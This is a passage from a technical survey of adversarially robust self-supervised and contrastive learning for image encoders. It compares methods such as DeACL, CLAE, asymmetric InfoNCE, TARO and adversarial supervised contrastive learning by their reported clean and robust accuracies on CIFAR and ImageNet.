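Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) try to avoid this choice in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*. They keep a separate encoder for clean images alongside two adversarially fine-tuned ones and use the encoders' confidence to decide between them. However, their method needs labels, and they assume the attacker builds the perturbation from a public encoder without knowing the final task.

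### Are separate statistics necessary?

Dual batch normalisation gives clean and perturbed inputs separate statistics and separate learned scales and shifts. Either change could explain its success. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, tested the two changes separately in supervised training on ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Their loss added a clean term to an adversarial term, much like the dual stream but with labels.

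When a ResNet-50 shared everything between clean and perturbed inputs, its robust accuracy fell almost to zero by the end of training. When it shared the statistics but had separate scales and shifts, it was as robust as with full dual batch normalisation. Layer normalisation and group normalisation, which process each image on its own and have no batch statistics to mix, also failed when fully shared and worked with separate scales and shifts. Mixed statistics therefore cannot be the whole cause of the failure. Xie and Yuille had found that shared group normalisation worked as well as dual batch normalisation. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this different result to the weaker attack in the earlier tests.

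Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, normally use layer normalisation and so have no batch statistics. A fully shared transformer nevertheless lost all its robustness. Giving it separate clean and adversarial versions of the classification token, a learned vector fed in alongside the patches, solved the problem with 768 extra parameters in a network of 86 million. The network reached 83.56% standard accuracy on ImageNet with the clean token and 49.87% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD with the adversarial token. Users can average the two tokens to trade one kind of accuracy for the other without retraining.

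Chenshuang Zhang, Chaoning Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, carried out a similar test on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, also in supervised training, and added AutoAttack. Except in the first row, the network uses its adversarial set during testing:

| What clean and perturbed inputs share in the normalisation layers | Standard accuracy, ε = 8/255 | PGD, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 |
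|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% | 0.48% |
| Only the statistics | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% | 23.43% |
| Only the scales and shifts | 85.49% | 49.39% | 42.96% | 10.64% |
| Nothing (dual batch normalisation) | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% | 23.14% |

At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, separating either component recovered most of the robustness. At 16/255, only separate scales and shifts were as effective as the full method. Testing with PGD alone would have missed the problem, since the fully shared network trailed dual batch normalisation by less than two points under PGD but by 39 points under AutoAttack.

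The two-domain explanation also has a measurement problem. Xie and Yuille compared clean and adversarial statistics taken from layers with different scales and shifts. When Chenshuang Zhang and colleagues used the same scales and shifts for both, the statistics almost coincided. The remaining gap was about as large as the one between clean images and images with random noise. Yet random noise of up to 16/255 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy only from 94.0% to 86.6%, while an attack of that size reduced it to zero.

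They propose that the network is learning two *tasks*, accuracy and robustness, and needs a few separate parameters for each. In support, they added a penalty like the one in TRADES, which draws the outputs for an image and its perturbed copy together. With a fully shared network at 16/255, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.48% to 23.60%, slightly above dual batch normalisation, with standard accuracy of 68.86% against 61.84%.

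These experiments undermine the usual reason for having two sets of parameters, but none of them used a contrastive loss, so they do not show that ACL could do without its second set. ACL's mixed pair already draws clean and perturbed views together, yet its robust accuracy fell to 35.60% with one shared set.

### Learning the representation first

If accuracy and robustness are competing tasks, another option is to learn them one after the other. *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (Chaoning Zhang, Kang Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach as DeACL.

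In the first stage, an ordinary encoder learns from unlabelled clean images, usually with SimCLR. It then stays frozen and serves as the teacher, f_T. In the second stage, a student encoder, f_S, trains against attacks, with the teacher's representations taking the place of labels:

$$L = d\left(f_S(x), f_T(x)\right) + \lambda\, d\left(f_S(x^{adv}), f_S(x)\right)$$

Here λ is 2, and d is a loss based on cosine similarity that is low when two vectors point the same way. The first term makes the student reproduce the teacher's representation of the clean image. The second draws the student's representation of the perturbed image towards its representation of the clean one. Five steps of PGD create the perturbed image by pushing the student's output away from the teacher's vector.

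A simpler loss that draws the perturbed image's representation directly to the teacher's vector performed worse. The better-performing loss has the same structure as TRADES.

DeACL's second stage pairs a perturbed image with its exact unperturbed copy, although a similar pairing made RoCL less robust. The pairing probably works in DeACL because the teacher has already learned to match different crops, so the second stage only has to add stability.

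Chaoning Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The first three accuracy columns are for a frozen encoder with a standard linear classifier:

| Method | Standard | PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack after adversarial full fine-tuning | Pretraining time (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 79.90% | 39.54% | 23.38% | 47.88% | 3.18 |
| ACL | 77.88% | 42.87% | 39.13% | 49.27% | 2.65 |
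| DeACL | 80.17% | 53.95% | 45.31% | 50.39% | 0.45 |

On CIFAR-10, DeACL's accuracy under AutoAttack was 6.18 points higher than ACL's with a frozen encoder and 1.12 points higher after full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100 with a frozen encoder, DeACL led ACL by 4.01 points under AutoAttack and 5.28 on clean images. DeACL also beat AdvCL, a slower single-stage method, under AutoAttack on both datasets, though AdvCL was slightly more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images.

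ACL's robust accuracy in this table is much higher than the 30.31% that Jiang and colleagues reported for a standard linear classifier. The attack cannot explain the difference, since ACL's accuracy was 39.13% even under AutoAttack. The settings for training the encoder or the linear layer probably differed, so comparing figures between papers is risky.

DeACL is faster because it does not run attacks during the long contrastive stage. Suppose contrastive learning takes ten times as many epochs as supervised training, and attacks make each epoch seven times slower. Doing both at once takes 70 times as long as ordinary supervised training, compared with about 17 times as long for doing one after the other.

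### Where the improvement comes from

Separating the stages also lets each use its own settings. Contrastive learning works best with strong augmentation and little weight decay (a penalty that keeps the network's weights small), while adversarial training tends to need weaker augmentation and more weight decay. A single-stage method has to compromise, but DeACL can use the usual settings of supervised adversarial training in its second stage.

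These settings may account for much of DeACL's lead. With a weight decay of 0.0005 in its second stage, DeACL reached a robust accuracy of 53.95% under PGD and 45.31% under AutoAttack. When Chaoning Zhang and colleagues lowered the weight decay to 0.000001, the value used in RoCL and ACL, those figures fell to 40.45% and 34.77%, both below ACL's. They acknowledge that a similar search for settings might also improve the single-stage methods, although it would take far more computation.

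Adding negatives to DeACL's second stage lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.31% to 34.18%. SimCLR needs negatives partly to stop the encoder from giving every image the same representation, but the teacher in DeACL already gives different images different vectors.

The same experiments cast doubt on some comparisons of pairings. Xu and Yang had reported that AMOC, built on the contrastive method MoCo, beat ACL, built on SimCLR. But with identical second stages, DeACL's robust accuracy under PGD was 53.97% with a MoCo teacher and 53.95% with a SimCLR teacher. The gap between AMOC and ACL may therefore reflect training settings more than the choice of pairs.

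*Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) used DeACL, which starts from an existing encoder, to make pretrained encoders robust because the method does not depend on any particular later task and takes much less computation than adversarial training from scratch.

The approach works less well in larger networks. In *ProFeAT*, Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024) applied DeACL's loss to a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100. The teacher had 70.85% standard accuracy and no robustness. The student reached 50.71% standard accuracy and 24.63% accuracy under GAMA, a strong attack, compared with 59.88% and 25.89% for a network trained with TRADES and labels.

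They argue that a contrastive teacher's final layer specialises in telling individual images apart, so a student that imitates it closely loses other features that would help to identify classes. They also found that, without any attacks, the accuracy of a student copying a contrastive teacher dropped from 70.85% to 64.90%, while that of a student copying a supervised teacher of similar accuracy rose from 69.96% to 71.73%.

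They add a projection head to the student and compare it with the teacher only after that head, which leaves the student's underlying representation free to differ from the teacher's. In the adversarial experiment, this raised standard accuracy to 57.51% but lowered robust accuracy slightly, to 24.10%. Standard accuracy improved even though the average cosine similarity between the two networks' representations fell from 0.78 to 0.18.

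Chaoning Zhang and colleagues found that a projection head reduced both standard and robust accuracy in their smaller network. The full ProFeAT method therefore applies the stability loss mainly to the representation and the teacher's loss mainly after the head. Addepalli and colleagues report that, on the larger network, ProFeAT improved on earlier self-supervised methods by 3.5 to 8 points in standard accuracy and about 3 points in robust accuracy.

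## What do negative pairs contribute, and when do they do harm?

DeACL's second stage works better without negatives because its teacher already gives different images different vectors. An encoder that starts from random weights has no such teacher. If its loss only pulls positive pairs together, it can minimize that loss by giving every image the same vector. This failure, called representation collapse, makes the vectors useless for classification.

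### How negatives prevent collapse

Collapse happens easily in practice. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) introduced SimSiam, which trains on positive pairs alone and includes a safeguard against collapse. When Chen and He removed the safeguard, the loss quickly fell to its minimum because every output had become the same vector. A linear classifier on ImageNet then scored 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, compared with 67.7% when the safeguard was in place.

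InfoNCE discourages collapse because a collapsed encoder has a higher loss than one that separates positives from negatives. In a batch of 256 images, each anchor has one positive and 510 negatives. If the encoder has collapsed, the positive and the negatives are all equally similar to the anchor, so the positive's probability is 1/511 and the loss is log 511, or about 6.24. An encoder that gives the positive a similarity of 1 and every negative a similarity of 0 has a loss of about 4.25 at a temperature of 0.5.

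### Hard negatives

Some negatives affect training much more than others. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, worked out how InfoNCE divides its push among them. If negative k has similarity s_k to the anchor, its share of the total push is

$$r_k = \frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

where j runs over the negatives only. The total push on the negatives equals the pull on the positive. Negatives that closely resemble the anchor, called hard negatives, get the strongest push, especially at low temperatures.

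This emphasis on hard negatives seems to be a large part of why InfoNCE works. Wang and Liu tried a simpler loss that pushes all negatives equally, and it performed much worse. When they applied it only to the negatives nearest the anchor, it did about as well as InfoNCE or better. But too much emphasis also fails. As the temperature approaches zero, only the nearest negative counts, and a network trained that way learned nothing useful.

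### False negatives

Without labels, the negatives include images of the anchor's own class, and the hardest negatives are often among them. With ten equally common classes, about one negative in ten shares the anchor's class. In a batch of 256 CIFAR-10 images, the loss therefore wrongly pushes about 25 other images, or 51 views, away from the anchor. In a CIFAR-100 batch of the same size, it would do this to only two or three images.

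Same-class images make up one in ten negatives but tend to receive more than a tenth of the push, because they tend to resemble the anchor. Suppose that same-class negatives have a similarity of 0.5 to the anchor and all others 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the same-class negatives get about 20% of the push. At a temperature of 0.1, they get about 86%. Raising the temperature reduces the harm from these false negatives but spreads the images out less. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* calls this the uniformity-tolerance dilemma, and *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) adapts the temperature during training to try to ease it.

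Wang and Liu also point out that swapping the positions of two images in the representation, along with their augmented views, can leave the loss unchanged even if the swap separates two images of the same class. So the loss does not favor placing images of the same class, such as frogs, near each other. When an encoder does group them, Wang and Liu credit the strong augmentations and the network's capacity for abstraction.

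False negatives also weaken the instance-wise attack, which moves an image mainly towards the negatives most similar to it. If the nearest negative to a frog image is another frog image, the perturbed image may move towards it without crossing a class boundary. The training step then teaches the encoder to separate two frog images, which does not improve robust accuracy.

How often this happens is unclear. Under the similarities assumed above, images of other classes still contribute about four fifths of the push at RoCL's temperature of 0.5. RoCL's transfer experiment also suggests that its attack causes class errors.

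Some evidence suggests, but does not establish, that false negatives make networks less robust. Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, cite experiments by Gupta and colleagues that link the two. In the 2023 paper's own tests without adversarial training, contrastive learning without labels was less robust than the alternatives that used labels. However, labels do more than remove false negatives. The RoCL researchers also found SimCLR, which does not use labels, more robust than supervised contrastive learning, though both scored below 1% under attack.

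### Making negatives harder: CLAE

If hard negatives contribute the most to learning, a trainer could create them deliberately. Ho and Vasconcelos did this with adversarial perturbations in CLAE (NeurIPS 2020). They wanted to learn better ordinary representations and state that they were not trying to make networks robust to attacks.

They begin by reading InfoNCE as a classification loss in which every image in the batch is its own class. An ordinary classifier has a weight vector for each class and compares the input with all of them. In contrastive learning, the vectors of the other views play the part of those weights. A supervised attack perturbs the classifier's input. CLAE instead perturbs the images whose vectors serve as the class weights:

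$$x_k^{adv} = x_k + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x_k}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\ell_i\right)$$

Here B is the number of images in the batch and ℓ_i is the contrastive loss for anchor i. Each perturbed image appears in the loss of every anchor, once as a positive and B − 1 times as a negative. The sum therefore increases when a perturbation makes image k less similar to its own partner and more similar to the other anchors. The attack takes one step, so it needs much less compute than seven-step PGD.

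The training loss adds a clean term, which matches two augmented views, to an adversarial term, which matches a view with its perturbed copy. CLAE also uses dual batch normalisation. Ho and Vasconcelos added this scheme to three contrastive methods: a basic contrastive loss, SimCLR, and UEL, which has an extra term that discourages the network from mistaking one image for another. These are standard accuracies for a linear classifier on a ResNet-18 encoder, without and with CLAE at ε = 0.03:

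| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loss | 79.65% → 79.94% | 51.82% → 52.04% | 31.71% → 32.82% |
| UEL | 80.63% → 80.94% | 52.99% → 54.27% | 32.32% → 33.72% |
| SimCLR | 83.27% → 83.32% | 53.79% → 55.52% | 40.11% → 41.62% |

The gains are consistent but small. On CIFAR-10 they are about the size of the variation between runs, while on the datasets with more classes they mostly exceed one point. False negatives may explain this difference, since making negatives harder does more damage when one in ten is false than when one in a hundred is. Ho and Vasconcelos did not test this explanation, and the difference could also arise because accuracy on CIFAR-10 has less room to rise.

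Harder examples partly made up for smaller batches. On CIFAR-100, SimCLR with CLAE scored 54% with 64 images per batch, slightly more than SimCLR alone with 256. Larger networks also gained more from CLAE. Moving from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-101 added up to five points with CLAE and at most one without it.

Stronger attacks did not give better representations. Raising ε from 0.03 to 0.07 usually lowered accuracy slightly, and PGD did slightly worse than the one-step attacks, though both stronger attacks still generally beat training without attacks. The attack was weak by supervised standards, lowering the final classifier's accuracy by only 20%. Ho and Vasconcelos attribute this to the "class weights", which change with every batch and so give the attack no stable direction.

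### Asymmetric InfoNCE

In robust training, a perturbed view can cause problems even when all the negatives are genuine. Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022) describe a conflict they call identity confusion in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*. The attack moves an image's perturbed view close to one of the image's negatives. Training then pulls the clean view towards the perturbed view and pushes it away from that negative, which is in almost the same place.

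A simple case shows how the forces cancel. Let the clean anchor have vector z, the perturbed positive z_A, and a single negative z_N with probability P_N. Ignoring the scaling of vectors to equal length, the training step moves z in the direction

$$\frac{P_N}{\tau}\left(z_A - z_N\right)$$

If the attack succeeds completely, the adversarial view's embedding z_A equals the negative's embedding z_N. With only one negative, the pull towards z_A and the push away from z_N then cancel, so the anchor, which is the clean view, receives no training signal. With more negatives, the two cancel only partially, and the clean view may drift towards the wrong image.

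The usual similarity is symmetric, so training pulls the clean and perturbed views towards each other equally, even though only the perturbed view is in the wrong place. Yu and colleagues propose two changes to the loss, which a trainer can use separately or together.

#### Perturbed views as weaker positives

One change makes the perturbed view do most of the moving. It splits the similarity into two one-sided parts:

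$$\mathrm{sim}^{\alpha}(z_i,z_j) = \alpha\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(z_i,z_j) + (1-\alpha)\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(z_j,z_i)$$

Both parts have the same value, but each passes a gradient to only one of its vectors. $\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(a,b)$ moves a and treats b as fixed. If z_i is the clean view and z_j the perturbed one, α sets how far the clean view moves. The similarity is symmetric again when α is 0.5, and the clean view does not move when α is 0.

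The full loss keeps the ordinary symmetric term for two clean views and adds a weighted asymmetric term for each pair of one clean and one perturbed view. Yu and colleagues gradually raise α towards 0.5 as the average distance between clean and perturbed views shrinks, because the confusion should lessen as the encoder becomes robust.

#### Perturbed views as hard negatives

The other change pushes a perturbed view more strongly away from the images it has come to resemble. It multiplies each negative's exponential by an extra weight, exp(sim/τ), which is large when the pair is similar. The exponential is itself exp(sim/τ), so the weight squares it. This changes the relative pushes among the negatives just as halving the temperature would.

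Such a weight would also repel false negatives more strongly, so Yu and colleagues add a correction. Let π be the share of images that belong to the anchor's class. They estimate the total from true negatives by subtracting the amount that same-class images should contribute:

$$\frac{1}{1-\pi}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k\, e^{s_k/\tau} - \frac{N}{M}\,\pi \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{s_j/\tau}\right)$$

The first sum runs over the N negatives, with weights w_k, and the second over the anchor's M positives. The correction needs no labels because it uses the anchor's own views, including the perturbed ones, in place of other images of its class. But two crops of one frog usually resemble each other more than two different frogs do, which would make the correction too large. The trainer must also guess π, which Yu and colleagues treat as a hyperparameter.

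#### What the changes gained

Yu and colleagues added the two changes to RoCL and to AdvCL, the slower single-stage method that DeACL beat under AutoAttack. With a frozen ResNet-18 and a standard linear classifier, they measured the following standard and robust accuracies, the latter under 20-step PGD:

| Method | CIFAR-10 standard | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 standard | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
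| RoCL | 83.84% | 38.98% | 55.71% | 18.49% |
| RoCL, weaker positives | 87.63% | 41.46% | 59.30% | 21.34% |
| RoCL, hard negatives | 84.14% | 40.00% | 58.77% | 21.17% |
| RoCL, both | 85.69% | 42.96% | 59.74% | 22.54% |
| AdvCL | 81.35% | 51.00% | 47.98% | 27.99% |
| AdvCL, both | 83.15% | 52.65% | 50.59% | 29.12% |

Weaker positives raised both RoCL's standard and robust accuracy, which is unusual in this field and fits the claim that the symmetric loss was wasting part of its training signal. After adversarial full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, using both changes still added 2.41 points of robust accuracy to RoCL but only 0.39 to AdvCL.

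The results are less favourable under AutoAttack, especially on CIFAR-10. With a standard linear classifier, the two changes together lowered AdvCL's AutoAttack accuracy from 43.48% to 42.92%. With an adversarially trained linear classifier, they lowered RoCL's from 31.81% to 30.37%, although its accuracy under a stronger version of PGD rose by about a point. With full fine-tuning, the two changes raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.36 points for RoCL and 0.70 for AdvCL.

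The gains held up better on CIFAR-100, where AdvCL with a standard linear classifier improved from 19.57% to 21.43% under AutoAttack. Hard negatives alone added 1.66 points there but only 0.20 on CIFAR-10. As with CLAE, emphasising hard negatives helped more on the dataset with fewer false negatives.

#### Which parts matter

In some ablations, Yu and colleagues used a stripped-down method with two clean views and one perturbed view. A fixed α raised standard accuracy from 78.90% to 81.29% and left robust accuracy at about 50.2%. Increasing α during training raised standard accuracy less, to 79.46%, but raised robust accuracy to 51.37%. With both changes, the stripped-down method matched AdvCL and took 101 seconds per epoch instead of 182.

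Values of α below 0.5 generally helped, though performance began to drop once α fell below 0.2. At α = 1, where only the clean views move towards the perturbed ones, all images collapsed to the same point. Yu and colleagues take this to confirm that perturbed views pull clean images towards other images. The result also shows that collapse can occur even with negatives in the loss.

The correction for false negatives made a smaller difference than the extra weights. Removing the correction from AdvCL with hard negatives lowered robust accuracy by 1.35 points with a standard linear classifier but by only 0.06 after full fine-tuning. Removing only the extra weights lowered standard accuracy from 81.34% to 76.93% and robust accuracy from 52.96% to 50.01%. That is worse than AdvCL without either, so the correction alone seems to do harm. It may subtract too much, as the use of an image's own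 views would suggest.

### Learning without negatives

Training can also avoid collapse without negatives. *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020) introduced BYOL, which uses two networks. The online network learns by gradient descent, while the target network's weights are a slowly moving average of the online network's weights. A small extra network, the predictor, takes the online network's output for one view and is trained to match the target network's output for the other. In the paper's ablations, training without negatives worked well only with both the target network and the predictor.

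SimSiam is simpler. It sends both views through the same encoder and projection head to get vectors z_1 and z_2, and a predictor turns them into p_1 and p_2. The loss is

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sim}\left(p_1, \mathrm{stopgrad}(z_2)\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sim}\left(p_2, \mathrm{stopgrad}(z_1)\right)$$

Chen and He's collapse experiment removed a safeguard called the stop-gradient operation. This operation treats a vector as a fixed target, so in each term the encoder can move the prediction towards the target but cannot move the target. Removing the predictor also reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

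A collapsed encoder would still have the lowest possible loss, so it is not obvious why training avoids collapse. Chen and He hypothesize that SimSiam alternates between choosing a target vector for each image and adjusting the encoder to match the targets. *Towards the Generalization of Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports that SimSiam separates the classes during training even though its loss has no term for separating them, but leaves the theory to further work.

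Methods that train without negatives, such as SimSiam and BYOL, avoid false negatives and do not need large batches. SimSiam scored 66.1% on ImageNet with 64 images per batch and 68.1% with 256. But these methods still need adversarial examples during training to make an encoder robust. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) tested five BYOL variants on ImageNet, and none exceeded 0.1% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong gradient-based method.

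### Giving the attack a target

An untargeted attack on BYOL or SimSiam can only move one view's output away from the other view's. For BYOL, Qi and Shah define the attack as the perturbation within the budget that maximises the squared distance between the two normalised outputs.

Kim, Ha and colleagues proposed TARO mainly for this case. Its attack step moves the image towards the chosen target, x′:

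$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(0,\epsilon)}\left(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{\delta^t}\,\mathrm{sim}(x+\delta^t, x')\right)\right)$$

Here sim compares the network's outputs for the two images, as in SimSiam's loss. TARO attacks both views this way. The training step then pulls each perturbed view towards a clean view and the other perturbed view, with no negatives. For RoCL and ACL, the attack keeps InfoNCE's negatives but replaces the positive with the chosen target.

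These are the results on CIFAR-10 with a frozen ResNet-18 and a standard linear classifier:

| Method | Standard | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL, untargeted | 72.65% | 16.20% | 0.01% |
| BYOL, TARO | 84.52% | 31.20% | 22.01% |
| SimSiam, untargeted | 71.78% | 32.28% | 24.41% |
| SimSiam, TARO | 74.87% | 44.71% | 36.39% |
| RoCL | 78.14% | 42.89% | 27.19% |
| RoCL, TARO | 80.06% | 45.37% | 27.95% |
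| ACL | 79.96% | 39.37% | 35.97% |
| ACL, TARO | 78.45% | 39.71% | 35.81% |

With targets, SimSiam was slightly more robust than ACL under AutoAttack and about nine points more robust than RoCL, but it was less accurate than both on clean images. Adding targets hardly changed the robustness of the two contrastive methods under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, TARO raised SimSiam's robust accuracy under PGD from 13.34% to 22.18%, above RoCL's 17.17%. SimSiam's standard accuracy was 36.02%, still about ten points below RoCL's.

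The BYOL baseline is probably too weak. Kim, Ha and colleagues made their own version of an earlier robust BYOL method whose code was not public, and they suggest that theirs did worse because the original used 40 attack steps and a larger network. But they also cite a result of 37.88% from the original work with a ResNet-34 and ten attack steps, the same number they used, so the number of steps cannot explain most of the gap. Some of TARO's 15-point gain on BYOL under PGD may come from the weakness of the baseline.

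TARO scores targets by similarity and uncertainty, and similarity accounts for nearly all of the score's benefit to robustness. With SimSiam, choosing targets by similarity alone gave 36.12% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 36.39% with the full score. Choosing by uncertainty alone gave 32.51% but the highest standard accuracy, 78.43%. Similar targets work best even though they are more likely to share the image's class. This may be because the attack cannot reach a target that is too different within its perturbation budget, whereas a similar image from another class lies just across a decision boundary.

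### Is the missing direction the whole problem?

Kim, Ha and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem that, in a simplified linear model, an attack using only the positive produces smaller perturbations than one that also uses a negative or a target. The argument is not convincing, because in a linear model the perturbation that moves the output farthest always uses the full budget on at least one pixel value. Both attacks therefore produce perturbations of the largest permitted size, by the measure in the theorem, and can differ only in direction.

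Their pictures of the representation support the point about direction better. In a two-dimensional map of three CIFAR-10 classes, untargeted examples stayed near the clean images of their own class, while targeted ones lay near the class boundaries. Such maps distort distances, and this one shows only a few examples, but the large gain from random targets supports the same conclusion.

Even so, an attack without a target can work. RoCL reached nearly the same robust accuracy when its attack only increased the squared distance from the positive and the training loss kept its negatives. DeACL's attack also uses neither a target nor negatives, and training on it still produced a robust encoder. Negatives helped train both representations, in DeACL's case through the teacher. If different images already lie well apart, pushing an image away from its original position may be more likely to bring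 it close to a different image. SimSiam's encoder has to learn this separation while under attack, and a target supplies some of the information about other images that SimSiam's loss leaves out.

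## What changes when class labels choose the pairs?

With class labels, training can pull a frog image towards other frogs instead of pushing it away from them, which eliminates false negatives. But the method then needs the same labels as supervised adversarial training, so it is only worth using if it performs better.

### The supervised contrastive loss

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues introduced the loss in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, presented at NeurIPS in 2020. It keeps SimCLR's two views of each image, its encoder and its projection head, but changes the choice of positives. For an anchor i, let P(i) contain every other view in the batch with the same class label. The anchor's loss is

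$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where |P(i)| is the number of positives and k runs over all other views. With one positive, this is InfoNCE. In a batch of 256 CIFAR-10 images, an anchor has about 52 positives instead of SimCLR's one. As Google's *Extending Contrastive Learning to the Supervised Setting* (2021) points out, other images of the class also offer more variety than altered copies of the same photograph.

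The loss takes a logarithm for each positive and then averages, so a good match with one positive no longer hides a bad match with another, as it can in RoCL's loss. In the earlier example, where a clean anchor matches its perturbed copy poorly, this change raises the loss from 0.34 to 1.26 and the pull on the perturbed copy from 0.11 to 0.72. The new loss also pushes the other clean view away slightly, because that view already has more than an equal share of the probability. On ImageNet, accuracy was 78.7% with the average outside the logarithm and 67.4% with it inside.

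On clean images, the supervised contrastive loss slightly outperformed cross-entropy. With a ResNet-50, Khosla and colleagues reported accuracies of 96.0% against 95.0% on CIFAR-10 and 76.5% against 75.3% on CIFAR-100.

Labels both remove false negatives and add positives, and the added positives may matter more. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) attributes the susceptibility to false negatives, arguing that pushing same-class images apart narrows the gaps between classes. However, *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Luthra, Mishra and Galanti, 2025) found that removing false negatives alone changed the representation little. Two networks were trained from the same starting weights on the same batches, one with SimCLR's loss and the other with a version that leaves same-class images out of the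 negatives. Their representations stayed similar, especially with many classes or a high temperature. Networks trained with the full supervised contrastive loss or with cross-entropy resembled SimCLR less. These experiments did not involve attacks, though, and false negatives could still matter for robustness on CIFAR-10, which has few classes.

### Where the perturbed images enter

Class labels alone do not make the loss robust. Kim and colleagues measured 0.08% accuracy under PGD, and Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Achieving Efficient Robustness with Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning*, measured 0.0% under both a 250-step PGD attack and AutoAttack. Training has to include perturbed images, either before the classifier is trained or at the same time.

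Ghofrani and colleagues use class labels during pretraining. Their loss sums two equally weighted supervised contrastive terms, one for two augmented views of an image and one for the image and its perturbed copy. PGD creates the copy by increasing the second term. Because the labels make same-class images positives, moving one frog image's representation towards another's tends to lower the loss, so the attack is less likely to waste its limited perturbation on such a move.

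Bui and colleagues instead add the contrastive loss to supervised adversarial training. They call the method adversarial supervised contrastive learning, or ASCL. (A separate pretraining method, described in *Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning*, has the same name.) For each batch, ASCL works as follows:

1. Run ten steps of PGD to make a perturbed copy of every image.
2. Use each clean image and each perturbed copy in turn as an anchor.
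3. Take as positives the other version of the same image and both versions of every other image of its class. Everything else is a negative.
4. Update the encoder and the classifier together.

The full loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{SCL}}\,L_{\mathrm{SCL}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{VAT}}\,L_{\mathrm{VAT}}$$

L_CE is cross-entropy on the clean and perturbed images, and L_SCL is the supervised contrastive loss. L_VAT measures how much the network's output probabilities differ between an image and its perturbed copy. It is a consistency term, much like the penalty in TRADES.

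ASCL applies the contrastive loss to the vector that the classifier uses, without a projection head. On a small ResNet-20, adding a two-layer head lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 40.9% to 39.7%, while adding a single linear layer raised it to 41.3%. Bui and colleagues attribute the drop to the two-layer head's nonlinearity, because tight clusters in the head's output then do not guarantee tight clusters in the vectors the classifier uses.

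### Choosing among the images of a class

Forming pairs from every image in the batch may be wasteful. The network already represents dog images as far from shark images, so pushing them further apart teaches it little. Two dog images can also make a poor positive pair, since an attack may make one look like a cat and the other like a shark.

Bui and colleagues therefore select pairs by the network's current predictions as well as by the true labels. Their best variant compares the anchor only with other images for which the network predicts the same class as for the anchor. Of these, images that share the anchor's true label are positives and the rest are negatives. The rule is applied separately to each image and its perturbed copy, but the anchor's own clean or perturbed counterpart is always a positive.

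When the anchor is a correctly classified dog, the positives are other dogs that the network recognises, and the negatives are images that it mistakes for dogs. The rule has an odder effect when the network mistakes the anchor dog for a cat, because it pulls that dog towards other dogs mistaken for cats and pushes it away from cats that the network recognises.

With 128 images per batch, the unselective version gives each anchor an average of 26.4 positives and 228.6 negatives. By the end of training, the selective version uses 11.3 positives and 14.3 negatives. Selection raised the ResNet-20's accuracy under AutoAttack from 40.9% to 42.0%, but Bui and colleagues tested only 1,000 images, so the gain is 11 more images classified correctly. The result is stronger evidence that most negatives are unnecessary than that selection improves robustness.

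### Does the contrastive term add robustness?

In their main CIFAR-10 comparison, Bui and colleagues report 42.0% for ASCL under AutoAttack and 36.1% for supervised adversarial training, both with a ResNet-20. This comparison mixes the contrastive term with the consistency term. Their ablations separate the two, all at ε = 8/255:

| Network | Terms added to adversarial cross-entropy training | Standard | PGD | AutoAttack |
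|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 82.75% | 52.95% | 48.81% |
| ResNet-18 | Contrastive | 85.02% | 53.40% | 50.31% |
| ResNet-18 | Consistency | 83.73% | 53.00% | 49.39% |
| ResNet-18 | Both | 84.54% | 54.29% | 49.66% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.93% | 55.04% | 51.12% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Contrastive | 87.70% | 54.05% | 52.80% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Consistency | 85.96% | 54.76% | 51.87% |
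| WideResNet-34-10 | Both | 87.12% | 55.93% | 52.53% |
| ResNet-20 | None | 78.8% | 48.1% | 36.1% |
| ResNet-20 | Contrastive | 80.1% | 46.5% | 34.7% |
| ResNet-20 | Consistency | 75.4% | 53.0% | 40.0% |
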